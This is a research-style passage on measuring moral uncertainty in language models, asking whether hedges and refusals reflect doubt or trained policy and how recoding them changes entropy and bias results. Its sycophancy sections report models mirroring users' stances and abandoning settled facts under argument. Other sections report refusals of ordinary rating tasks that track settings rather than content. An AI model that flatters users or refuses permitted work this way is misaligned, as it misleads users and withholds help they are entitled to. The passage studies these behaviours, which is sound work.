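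In the moral case, one plausible version of a model might always answer "permissible" while the other always refuses. If refusals are counted as a separate category, the disagreement between the two versions is still 1 bit, even though neither has contradicted the other about whether the lie is permissible.

Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that conversation blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If a user asks about lying to a dying relative without saying what the relative wanted to know, the uncertainty is irreducible given that message, and so aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask for the missing detail, which makes the uncertainty reducible, and so epistemic. They conclude that missing context is strictly neither. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that a coin toss stops being purely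 random if we know the coin's exact physical state, and concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of analysis. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the two-way division "too crude" for language models but allows that it may be a useful foundation.

Some evidence supports keeping the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.78 with disagreement between human annotators on one dataset, while its epistemic estimate rose with the model's errors. But the aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the dataset included labels for that disagreement. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier study of image classifiers in which the two estimates, calculated with the standard entropy formula, were almost perfectly correlated.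 The separation may therefore come more from training on records of disagreement than from the formula.

Such tests are harder to run on moral questions, where there is no answer key for checking whether epistemic uncertainty predicts errors. Disagreement between people is easier to measure. Jayasekera and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the process that generated the data, so if the data are people's moral judgments, even a perfectly trained model will have high aleatoric uncertainty wherever people disagree. That uncertainty is a reasonable measure of controversy, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer or that further argument couldn't settle it.

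Someone who believes there is a fact about whether the lie is wrong can say that a model that splits between verdicts lacks knowledge of it, and call its uncertainty epistemic. Someone who thinks no such fact exists may call the same split aleatoric, or deny that it is uncertainty about anything. Refusals that follow a company's rules fit neither label well. Retraining could remove them, so they are epistemic if "epistemic" just means reducible, but a model can refuse without lacking any knowledge.

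Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are useful for roughly describing what a method is meant to capture and for deciding which new data to train on. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them and explain their purpose in using them. In work on moral questions, "within-prompt" and "between-prompt" are safer names for the two parts, as long as the researcher also states what differed between the prompts and how the calculation counted non-verdict answers.

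## Whether hedges and refusals reflect doubt or trained policy

The right way to count answers without a verdict depends partly on why models give them. Splitting a refusal evenly between the verdicts makes sense if the model has no settled verdict on the lie to the dying relative, but not if it was trained to withhold its verdicts on sensitive topics.

"Doubt" here means that the model's verdicts would vary if it had to give them. "Policy" means any trained habit of withholding verdicts, whether a developer wrote it down as a rule or it emerged as a side effect of training. Both terms describe behaviour and don't imply that a model feels unsure.

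### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | If non-verdict answers express doubt | If they express policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare questions by how evenly forced verdicts split | More non-verdict answers where the split is more even | No link, unless the policy targets those questions |
| Supply a missing fact | Fewer non-verdict answers | About as many |
| Ask the same question in another format | Little change | Possibly a large change |
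| Change what the prompt says about the user | Little change | Possibly a large change |
| Tell the model to choose | Divided verdicts | Verdicts that may be nearly unanimous |

The last test is easy to misread because refusals can disappear whether or not a model is in doubt. Suppose two models each decline to judge the lie eight times out of twenty. When a researcher forces a choice, both stop refusing, but one splits eleven to nine (0.99 bits) and the other nineteen to one (0.29 bits), so only the first looks doubtful. A prompt that forbids answers beginning "I cannot", as in MoralChoice and later in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, therefore shows that refusals are easy to remove, but not why they occurred.

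Forcing a model to give a verdict can also make entropy estimates misleading. Huang asked ten frontier models about twenty moral dilemmas, including separate questions on whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, usually answered "no" to both. Its average contrast between the two wordings was −0.91, where −1 would mean it always answered "no" to both. On a dilemma with that contrast and no overall lean, 4.5% of answers would favour the act when the model was asked if it approved, and 95.5% when it was asked if it opposed. The entropy would be 0.26 bits for each wording but 1 bit for the pooled answers, so a researcher who used only one wording would conclude that the model had little moral uncertainty.

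### Free and forced answers to the same questions

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that hedges reflect doubt. In *Mind the Gap*, they asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from a list of sixteen based on Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Models had to pick a value in one version but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other, where they gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons.

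The researchers dropped the neutral answers, ranked each model's values from the rest, and compared this ranking with one based on forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. The two rankings generally agreed better than when the model had to pick a value in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Dropping comparisons at random would have made the ranking noisier, so the neutral answers probably fell mostly on pairs where the model's preference was weak, as the doubt hypothesis predicts.

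This support is indirect because the models answered with no randomness and the study did not measure how much their forced verdicts would vary. Adding the neutral options may also have changed the decisive answers. When the dilemmas offered neutral options too, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. If neutral answers simply removed the weak preferences, the remaining choices should have matched the stated ranking even more closely. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of decisive answers left. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the prediction untested.

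The differences between models look more like trained policy than doubt. Given the same dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly continued to choose a side, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. When a model is neutral on almost every dilemma, a researcher can't tell from its answers which ones are hard for it.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports a pilot study in which models could choose a selfish option, an altruistic one or "Balanced", and every model chose "Balanced" every time. The researchers removed the middle option, demanded a single letter and told models that they were advising a friend, partly to reduce hedging that they attributed to training on human feedback. Doubt should vary between scenarios, so a constant 100% rate is poor evidence of it. But "Balanced" can also be a sensible verdict, since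 someone can keep part of a sum of money and give away the rest.

Whether models choose a middle option also depends on what that option is. In the kidney study they rarely chose to flip a coin, so a general reluctance to choose does not explain both results.

In the free-text test, Huang instead told models "You must decide", and they nearly always did. Their decisions agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (median correlation 0.87), and equally well with forced yes-or-no answers once Huang had balanced the wordings. So at least for well-known dilemmas, telling a model to decide doesn't produce arbitrary verdicts. But the test can't show why models refuse, because they seldom withheld a verdict.

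### Refusals that follow settings and formats

Huang flagged 4.30% of about 1.35 million trials as refusals, and the great majority of these refusals concerned two versions of one veterinary dilemma. With reasoning off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the courses of action in these versions. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none of 480 such requests during the same period.

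Longer reflection can't explain the change, because the model used a median of only seven reasoning tokens under that budget. Sonnet 4.6 had also begun refusing these items between two rounds of data collection. Both facts suggest the cause is how the provider trained or served the model, rather than doubt about the dilemma.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave 121 flagged answers, but 118 of them discussed the question and declined only to give a numerical moral rating. Of these 118, 81 were about assisted suicide. The model may have been uncertain about assisted suicide, but its refusal to score it from 0 to 10 is not evidence of uncertainty. Counting these answers as an even split between the two courses of action would record a refusal to use the format as moral uncertainty.

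In Huang's data, models did not consistently fail to answer more often when they were close to undecided. For nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, he compared dilemmas whose two options the model rated nearly equal with the rest. Unusable answers to forced yes-or-no questions, including refusals, were more common on the nearly equal dilemmas in three combinations, less common in five, and not visibly different in one.

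Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort showed the largest gap in the direction that doubt predicts, with usable answers 53.5% of the time near the tie and 74.7% elsewhere. But 2,399 of its 2,400 unusable answers became readable once Huang's software accepted a full stop inside bold text, and the other was a real refusal. A researcher who counted all 2,400 as hesitation would have mistaken a formatting problem for convincing evidence of doubt.

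### When users argue instead of asking

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, including abortion, euthanasia and the shape of the Earth. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In half of the five-turn conversations, this user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in the other half the user debated the topic without asking for one. Another model then classified the assistant's final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

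No model refused more than 1% of the time in the debates. The table shows the four models that refused most often when asked directly. "Mirroring" means agreeing with the supporter and disagreeing with the opponent on the same topic.

| Model | Conversations refused when asked | Topics mirrored when asked | Topics mirrored in debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.8% | 34.2% | 94.7% |
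| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 7.0% | 60.5% | 86.8% |

The topics stayed the same and only the conversation changed, so the drop supports the policy reading, but less strongly than it first appears, because part of it is built into the design. An assistant can't decline to give its opinion if nobody asks for it, and the debating user had instructions not to ask.

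The answers that replaced Llama 4 Maverick's refusals are some evidence that it had not been withholding settled verdicts, which the debates might have brought out. The number of topics on which it leaned the same way regardless of the user fell from eight to one. Across all 13 models, the median rate of mirroring rose from 50% to 79%. A model that always mirrors has an entropy of 0 bits with each user and 1 bit when a researcher pools answers to equal numbers of supporters and opponents.

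A model can also mirror a user without being in doubt. Some models that had affirmed evolution when asked directly yielded to a user who argued against it, so a trained tendency to agree can override a settled answer. Haiku 4.5, however, seldom mirrored users, and it took a consistent side on 50% of topics when asked and 60.5% in debate. Its refusals are therefore easier to read as policy than Llama's, although the study doesn't show what view, if any, lay behind a particular refusal.

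Llama's refusals were also inconsistent. It refused in 34 of 114 direct conversations. Nine of those refusals came from the three topics on which it refused all three users, and the other 25 came from topics on which at least one user got a reply. Each combination of topic and user had only one conversation, so some of this inconsistency may be chance, but it fits the finding that Claude Haiku 5.5's refusals varied with a user's politics.

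### Adding and removing information

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 100 opinion questions, each in a complete form and a form with key information removed. Raters judged 67.8% of answers to the complete questions to be balanced, compared with 27.0% of answers to the incomplete ones. If non-verdict answers expressed doubt about an incomplete question, they should have been rarer when the question was complete.

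Trained policy could explain this result if a complete question names a recognisable controversy and so triggers a balanced answer, while an incomplete one may not. But the models didn't necessarily give more verdicts, despite the lower figure, because they may have asked what the user meant instead. The comparison was also exploratory, so it counts against the view that these answers simply reflect doubt but doesn't refute it.

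The main part of the study used 142 factual questions, again in complete and incomplete forms. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered correctly, they hedged 16.4% of the time on incomplete questions and 8.2% on complete ones, so hedging did respond to missing information. When they answered wrongly, the difference was small and could have been chance (27.3% versus 22.3%).

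Overall, hedging was a weak sign of error. It separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, barely above chance, and 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. This finding applies only partly to moral questions. The score depends on an answer key, which contested moral questions lack. It also measures whether hedged answers are wrong, not whether the model would answer differently if asked again. And a speaker with a firm view on a moral controversy can still accurately say "people disagree about this", whereas few trivia questions call for such a remark.

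A warning about answers without hedges does carry over. When a question left out which person or thing it referred to, the models often guessed and answered in their usual tone. Only 5.7% of their attempted answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context. An unhedged answer that "the lie is permissible" may likewise rest on an unstated guess about what the relative wanted, so the absence of a hedge is poor evidence of a settled verdict.

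Requests for clarification are also easy to misclassify. The two raters agreed closely on which factual answers were correct, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong. Sadi and colleagues caught this in a later audit and relabelled 247 replies. Two coders of moral answers could agree just as closely while both misclassifying "it depends".

### What developers ask for

Some of this behaviour follows written instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and most of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) says the model should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda".

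In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists that version's principles, including assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion, asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty. The principles also say that no topic is off limits, apart from a separate set of restrictions.

We would expect a model following these principles to summarize both sides of contested moral questions and to give conditional answers when a question leaves out something important. We wouldn't expect flat refusals, so if an OpenAI model refused to discuss whether a lie is wrong, that would more plausibly be a side effect of training than a result of the written policy. A hedge can reflect both training and doubt, since a model trained to express uncertainty may do so when it is in fact uncertain.

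A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, after five turns of direct questioning, GPT-5.4 gave at least one of the three users a non-neutral answer on every one of the 38 topics. The judge looked only at the last turn, so the model may well have started with the balance the Spec asks for and given it up under pressure. Researchers usually compute semantic entropy from several first replies to the same prompt, so the estimate would mostly reflect how the model behaves before that pressure.

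The rules leave room for interpretation. In August 2025, OpenAI reported comparing people's rankings of possible replies with those of a model applying the Spec. It called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warned that the rankings depended on which model interpreted it. Mahajan and colleagues cite related work in which models trained on the same specification behaved differently when its principles conflicted. A model's answers may therefore vary because it is unclear whether a rule applies, even if its verdicts on the moral question would stay the same.

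OpenAI also revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how to handle unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update covering human intent and personalisation, among other subjects. A change in the non-verdict share between two versions of a model may reflect a change in these rules, so researchers should record when they collected their samples.

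### When policy and doubt coincide

Developers ask for balance mainly on questions where people disagree. Models learn from what people write, so their forced verdicts are likely to be divided on many of the same questions. The share of non-verdict answers could therefore rise with the spread of forced verdicts even if policy caused all of them. Observing this rise can't confirm the doubt hypothesis without a further control, even though it is the prediction that looks most favourable to that hypothesis.

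One solution is to choose questions where either doubt or a trained policy is present, but not both. The table gives invented forced-choice results for a well-known controversy and for an ordinary family dispute that developers are unlikely to have had in mind.

| Question | Forced verdicts | Non-verdict answers if doubt is the cause | Non-verdict answers if policy is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
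| Assisted dying, one case | 19 to 1 | Few | Many |
| Assisted dying, another case | 11 to 9 | Many | Many |
| Who should inherit an aunt's piano, one case | 19 to 1 | Few | Few |
| Who should inherit an aunt's piano, another case | 11 to 9 | Many | Few |

Only the top and bottom rows separate the hypotheses. None of the studies above sorted its questions this way, so their evidence on doubt is indirect.

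Older work shows that training can make hedges more informative. Tomani and colleagues found that hedge counts identified unanswerable questions particularly well for versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback. Researchers therefore can't dismiss a hedge as uninformative just because training produced it.

Researchers could also look for signs of doubt inside a model, but refusal may be a poor place to start. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues that refusal draws on only part of what a model represents and responds mainly to harm, with exceptions across model families. Its materials include contrasts that have little to do with harmful requests, such as a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist and one who merely slows down for a cyclist ahead. If refusals of moral questions work the same way, they may indicate that a topic resembles something dangerous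 but reveal very little about whether the model's verdict is settled.

### What each kind of answer most plausibly indicates

| Kind of answer | Most plausible reading | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Policy, or an objection to the format | Refusals change with settings, users and the form of the conversation |
| Both-sides summary | A policy of balance, often on questions where verdicts would also be divided | Developers ask for it, and it was more common when opinion questions were complete |
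| Conditional answer that names a fact | A gap in the question | A clarified prompt can test whether the fact changes the verdict |
| Bare "it depends" | A weak preference in some models and a habit in others | Dropping such answers improved value rankings, but some models gave them almost every time |
| Statement of not knowing | Doubt, unless the prompt suggested the phrase | It is the only non-verdict answer that directly reports a lack of a verdict |
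| Hedged verdict | Some doubt, though the wording is a poor guide to how much | Hedging increased when information was missing but predicted errors weakly |

These readings are defaults, and a model's record can overturn them. If a model says "it depends" on 5% of questions, and its verdicts on those questions are unusually divided when it is forced to choose, the phrase is good evidence of doubt for that model. The phrase is almost worthless as evidence about any one question if the model uses it on 99% of them. Before deciding how to count a model's answers, researchers can check which case applies by forcing a choice on a sample of the same questions, in opposite wordings.

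## What recoding the same answers does to measured results

A researcher can find out how much a model's non-verdict answers affect a result, whatever those answers express, by scoring the same set of answers in two ways. Few studies do this, and the most thorough one measures political stance, not entropy. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

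### Political answers under two codings

In most of the conversations, a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned view on the topic. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified every reply and gave a score from 0 to 10 to those that took a position. For abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

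A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, so the study's refusals include most kinds of answers that give no verdict. But "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position because it endorses a balanced view.

The main result for each system is a slope, the number of points the average answer moves when the user's view moves one step along a five-step scale, for example from moderately to strongly liberal. Timoneda calculated the slopes without refusals and again with every refusal scored at 5, the midpoint of the answer scale.

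| Topic and system | Answers refused | Slope without refusals | Slope with refusals at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion, GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Abortion, Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Climate change, Gemma 4 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
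| Catalan independence, Grok 4.3 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.47 |

One formula explains most of these changes. If a system takes a position in a fraction a of its answers to a group of users, and those positions average s, then scoring refusals at 5 makes the group's average 5 + a(s − 5). DeepSeek's positions on abortion averaged 8.21 for strongly liberal users and 0.09 for strongly conservative ones, but it took a position in only 26% and 16% of its answers, respectively. Scoring the refusals at 5 changes the averages to 5.83 and 4.21, which reduces the gap from 8.12 points to 1.62.

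Gemma's slope on climate change rises under midpoint scoring mainly because its refusals were concentrated among sceptical users. It took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two sceptical groups, and when it did, it nearly always agreed with the scientific consensus. If half of a group's answers score 9.5 and the other half are refusals scored as 5, the group averages 7.25, although no answer was close to that score.

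Refusals affected Grok's results on Catalan independence, even though the slope across all five groups barely moved. Grok's positions leaned against independence for every group, and it answered 56% of questions from strong opponents of independence but only 5% from strong supporters. Scoring refusals as the midpoint pulled every group's average towards 5, and the strong supporters' average moved furthest. This widened the gap between the two extreme groups from 0.7 to 1.9 points.

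Dividing non-verdict answers evenly between two verdicts has the same effect on shares. If a fraction r of answers are non-verdicts and "permissible" makes up a fraction q of the verdicts, its share's distance from one half shrinks from q − ½ to (1 − r)(q − ½). Even division can therefore hide a difference between two wordings when the model refuses often under both, and can create a difference when it refuses under only one. The size of the effect on a slope doesn't carry over to entropy, because a slope compares averages and entropy measures spread. A system that always answers 5 has the same average as one that alternates between 0 and 10, but their entropies are 0 bits and 1 bit.

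The midpoint was a fair but imperfect score for the refusals. In a pilot with an earlier GPT model, a person scored 555 abortion answers that the two judges had excluded, nearly all because they were refusals. The person gave 347 of them a 5, the midpoint, 203 a 6 and five a 7. More than a third seemed to lean slightly towards legality, though only one person scored them and they all came from one model.

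Midpoint scoring also hid a change between two versions of Grok. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But among answers to strongly liberal users that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed.

Recoding also changed the results for answers that did give a verdict. The last message about Nazism asked whether it was evil or not, and most systems replied "Yes." The judges scored each reply without seeing the question, and often one gave it a 5 and the other a 0. Gemma's average for that message was 5.26, which looks like neutrality, but it rose to 10 when Timoneda scored such replies in context. Entailment judges have the same problem with a bare "No".

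### Lee bounds

Worst-case bounds are too wide to be very informative for systems that refuse this often. For DeepSeek on abortion, the gap between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users could be anywhere from −6.26 to 9.51 points. Timoneda therefore also used a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 for studying the effect of job training on wages. Wages are missing for people without jobs, and training may change who has a job.

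The method adds one assumption, which is that switching a user from one identity to the other can only add answers or only remove them. DeepSeek answered strongly liberal users more often, so every conversation in which it answered a conservative would also have produced an answer for a liberal. The liberal answers then include some extra ones with no conservative counterpart. Their share is

(a₁ − a₂)/a₁,

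where a₁ is the higher answering rate and a₂ the lower. For DeepSeek this is about 40%.

Nobody knows which answers are the extra ones, so the researcher calculates the gap twice, once without the highest-scoring 40% of the liberal answers and once without the lowest-scoring 40%. For conversations that would get an answer under either identity, the true gap lies between the two results, 7.77 and 8.39 points, so DeepSeek's answers clearly followed the user.

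Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and 5% of strongly liberal ones. The method removes 86% of the conservative answers, after which the gap in stance could be anywhere from −0.43 to 4.57, so it is unclear whether Claude's stance followed the user. Its willingness to answer did depend on the user, since it refused about 97% of the time with everyone except strong conservatives. If we weight the five identities equally and record only whether Claude took a position, the published rates imply about 0.11 bits of between-prompt uncertainty, all of which is lost when refusals are excluded.

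Lee bounds are less useful for entropy than for the share of "permissible" verdicts. In the earlier example, one wording drew 90 "permissible" and 10 "wrong" answers, while another drew 80 refusals and 10 of each verdict. The method keeps 20 of the first wording's 100 verdicts, to match the second's 20. Those kept could all be "permissible", or they could be ten of each. The difference in the share of "permissible" is then between 0 and 50 percentage points, narrower than the worst-case range of 0 to 80. But the entropy of the kept verdicts could be as low as 0 or as high as 1 bit, the full range for two verdicts.

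The assumption is also harder to interpret when applied to a model. It makes sense to speak of workers who would be employed with or without training, because both outcomes belong to the same person. Two answers sampled separately under two prompts have no such link, unless we imagine pairing them by random seed.

### Refusals that fall on one group

Researchers who audit models for bias often discard refusals before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how including refusals changes the results. They asked three small open models about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, who was either American or North Korean. They collected 360 responses about how the model would feel and another 360 about what should be done.

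Only Llama 3.1 refused. In the first set it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and in the second set it refused 58 and 33. The researchers scored the responses with seven automatic measures of bias, including word lists and language-model judges. The table gives the ratio of bias in responses about North Koreans to bias in responses about Americans, for the four measures that best distinguished between responses in the first set.

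| Measure | Refusals left out | Refusals included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Including the refusals made the group with more refusals look better treated on the first three measures, because a polite refusal usually counts as unbiased. The HurtLex ratio moved in the opposite direction only because the HurtLex list contains "can", which its software extracted from "I can't". Without that entry, the ratio with refusals included was 0.77.

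The results also depended on how the researchers detected refusals. In the second set, the original search missed twenty refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Counting those refusals as ordinary answers would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues argue that no measure that scores one response at a time can detect a difference in refusal rates, and they recommend reporting those rates by group. Entropy can also miss the difference, even when refusals form their own category. If we pool each group's 60 responses in the first set and record only whether Llama refused, the entropies are 0.86 bits for North Koreans and 0.92 for Americans. These are nearly equal even though Llama refused one group more than twice as often, because a refusal rate of 30% gives the same entropy as one of 70%. The difference appears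 only when we compare the groups, which gives 0.11 bits of mutual information between group and refusal.

The study can't establish how common such disparities are. All the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters, and prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions.

### Refusing one side or both

Refusals can also raise a measure of bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of invented war scenarios that were identical except that the two countries had swapped roles. A judge scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 (no difference) to 15. Refusing one version and answering the other counted as unequal treatment, but refusing both in the same way did not.

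The researchers then recalculated the scores after dropping pairs with a refusal, and separately after dropping pairs in which the model disputed the scenario's facts.

| Model | All pairs | Without refusals | Without disputed scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
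| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 3.56 | 3.27 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused about equally often, in 21% and 22% of responses. But when GPT-OSS-120B refused, it usually refused both versions in a pair. It refused only one version in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-122B. These one-sided refusals made Qwen3.5-122B look much less even-handed, while GPT-OSS-120B's consistent refusals made it look slightly more so, much as a model that always refuses gets an entropy of zero.

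Qwen3.5-122B scores highest of the seven models on all pairs but only fifth when refusals are excluded. This resembles the ranking reversals calculated earlier for entropy, but it isn't clean evidence of a reversal. Abboud and colleagues warn that each model refused different pairs, so a model's score without refusals can be compared only with its own score on all pairs. Nearly all the responses were also generated without randomness, so they can't be used to estimate entropy.

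### What the moral data allow

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit disputes comes closer, since it measured entropy on moral questions. They divided the entropy of each dispute's fifteen labels by log 5, so that 1 would mean an even spread over the five possible labels, including INFO ("Not Enough Info"). The average ranged from 0.043 (0.10 bits) for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 (0.36 bits) for DeepSeek V3.

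Another researcher could recode these labels by excluding INFO or dividing it among the other four. INFO was rare in the two structured formats for which the paper gives a rate, at 0.2% when the explanation came first and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt. But even a small share could matter for a model as consistent as GPT-4.1. If fourteen labels agree and the fifteenth is INFO, the entropy is 0.35 bits when INFO is a separate category and zero when it is excluded. At a rate of 2%, the 200 disputes would yield 60 INFO labels. If each fell in a different dispute whose other labels agreed, they would add 0.11 bits to the average, about as much as GPT-4.1's entire entropy. At 0.2%, they would add 0.01 bits. The averages alone don't show how much INFO labels contributed, so the number of INFO labels should be reported with them.

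Excluding INFO would also lower the divisor, which is the maximum entropy, from 2.32 bits to 2, because only four labels would remain. A dispute with no INFO labels would therefore score 16% higher.

Models gave many more non-verdict answers when the researchers sent only the dispute, with no instructions. A classifier labeled 21% of these free-text replies to unaltered disputes "No Verdict". The choice of treatment would matter most for these non-verdict answers, but the study collected only one free-text reply per model and text, which is too few to estimate entropy for a single dispute.

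The non-verdict label, INFO, also had a different meaning for free-text replies to posts in their original form. The classifier's instructions were to use it for a response that "only provides advice or summary without any moral judgment", and one of their examples was a refusal to judge right and wrong. Recoding INFO as "it depends" would therefore suit the structured answers but not the free-text ones. The classifier also overused the label, assigning it to 40% of a validation sample in which people assigned it to 15–19%.

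The free-text replies provide a rough test of what excluding non-verdict answers does. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of structured answers and 9.2% of free-text ones. Excluding the non-verdict replies raises the second figure to about 12%. Even if every one of those replies concealed a judgment against the narrator, the figure would be about 30%, still below 38.2%. The figures may come from slightly different sets of texts, but the gap is large. Removing the instructions seems to have changed the verdicts as well as hidden some of them, so no way of counting the free-text replies would recover the structured result.

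### A direct test

No study seems to have computed semantic entropy on the same moral answers coded in two or more ways, although one may exist. *From Answers to Interpretations* has the nearest design. It grouped the same set of clarifications in four ways and computed the entropy each time, but the questions were factual and the groups contained interpretations of a question rather than answers to it.

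The political audit does allow a small calculation of this kind. In 50 conversations per system, the user opened with the question about abortion and revealed nothing about themselves, which amounts to 50 samples from one fixed prompt. Excluding replies on which the judges disagreed, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma refused every time. The entropy for all four is 0 bits, 1 bit or undefined, depending on how refusals are counted. Models that always refuse are common on this question, at least when nobody presses for an answer.

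GPT-5.5 refused only 2% of the time, but the paper reports the average of its positions, not their distribution, so the entropy of its answers can't be calculated. Timoneda plans to release every transcript and label when the paper is published, which would make the calculation possible.

A fuller test would need free-text answers to a range of moral questions, with enough samples to leave a usable number of verdicts. If a model gives no verdict 80% of the time, 50 samples leave about ten verdicts and 250 leave about fifty. The test would also need several wordings of each question to compare the within-prompt and between-prompt parts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected free-text replies but did not repeat the questions. The kidney-allocation study by Dickerson and colleagues repeated its questions 60 times, but its models chose from a list and seldom picked the indecisive option.

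At least two people should label a sample of the answers by kind, separating refusals from conditional answers and both-sides summaries. The clusters should be the same for every model and wording, or a difference in clustering could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* does this by pooling all the answers and clustering them once. The researcher would also need forced-choice answers to the same questions.

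The test would still need a standard for judging the treatments. One candidate is how well each entropy predicts which verdicts change when someone rewrites the dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made this comparison for their own measure, computing entropy from fourteen of the fifteen samples and using the remaining one as the verdict that might change. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. But the result may depend on whether a move from "wrong" to "it depends" counts as a change. Counting it favours treatments that keep non-verdict answers as a category, and not counting it favours those that leave them out, so a fair test would include results for both.
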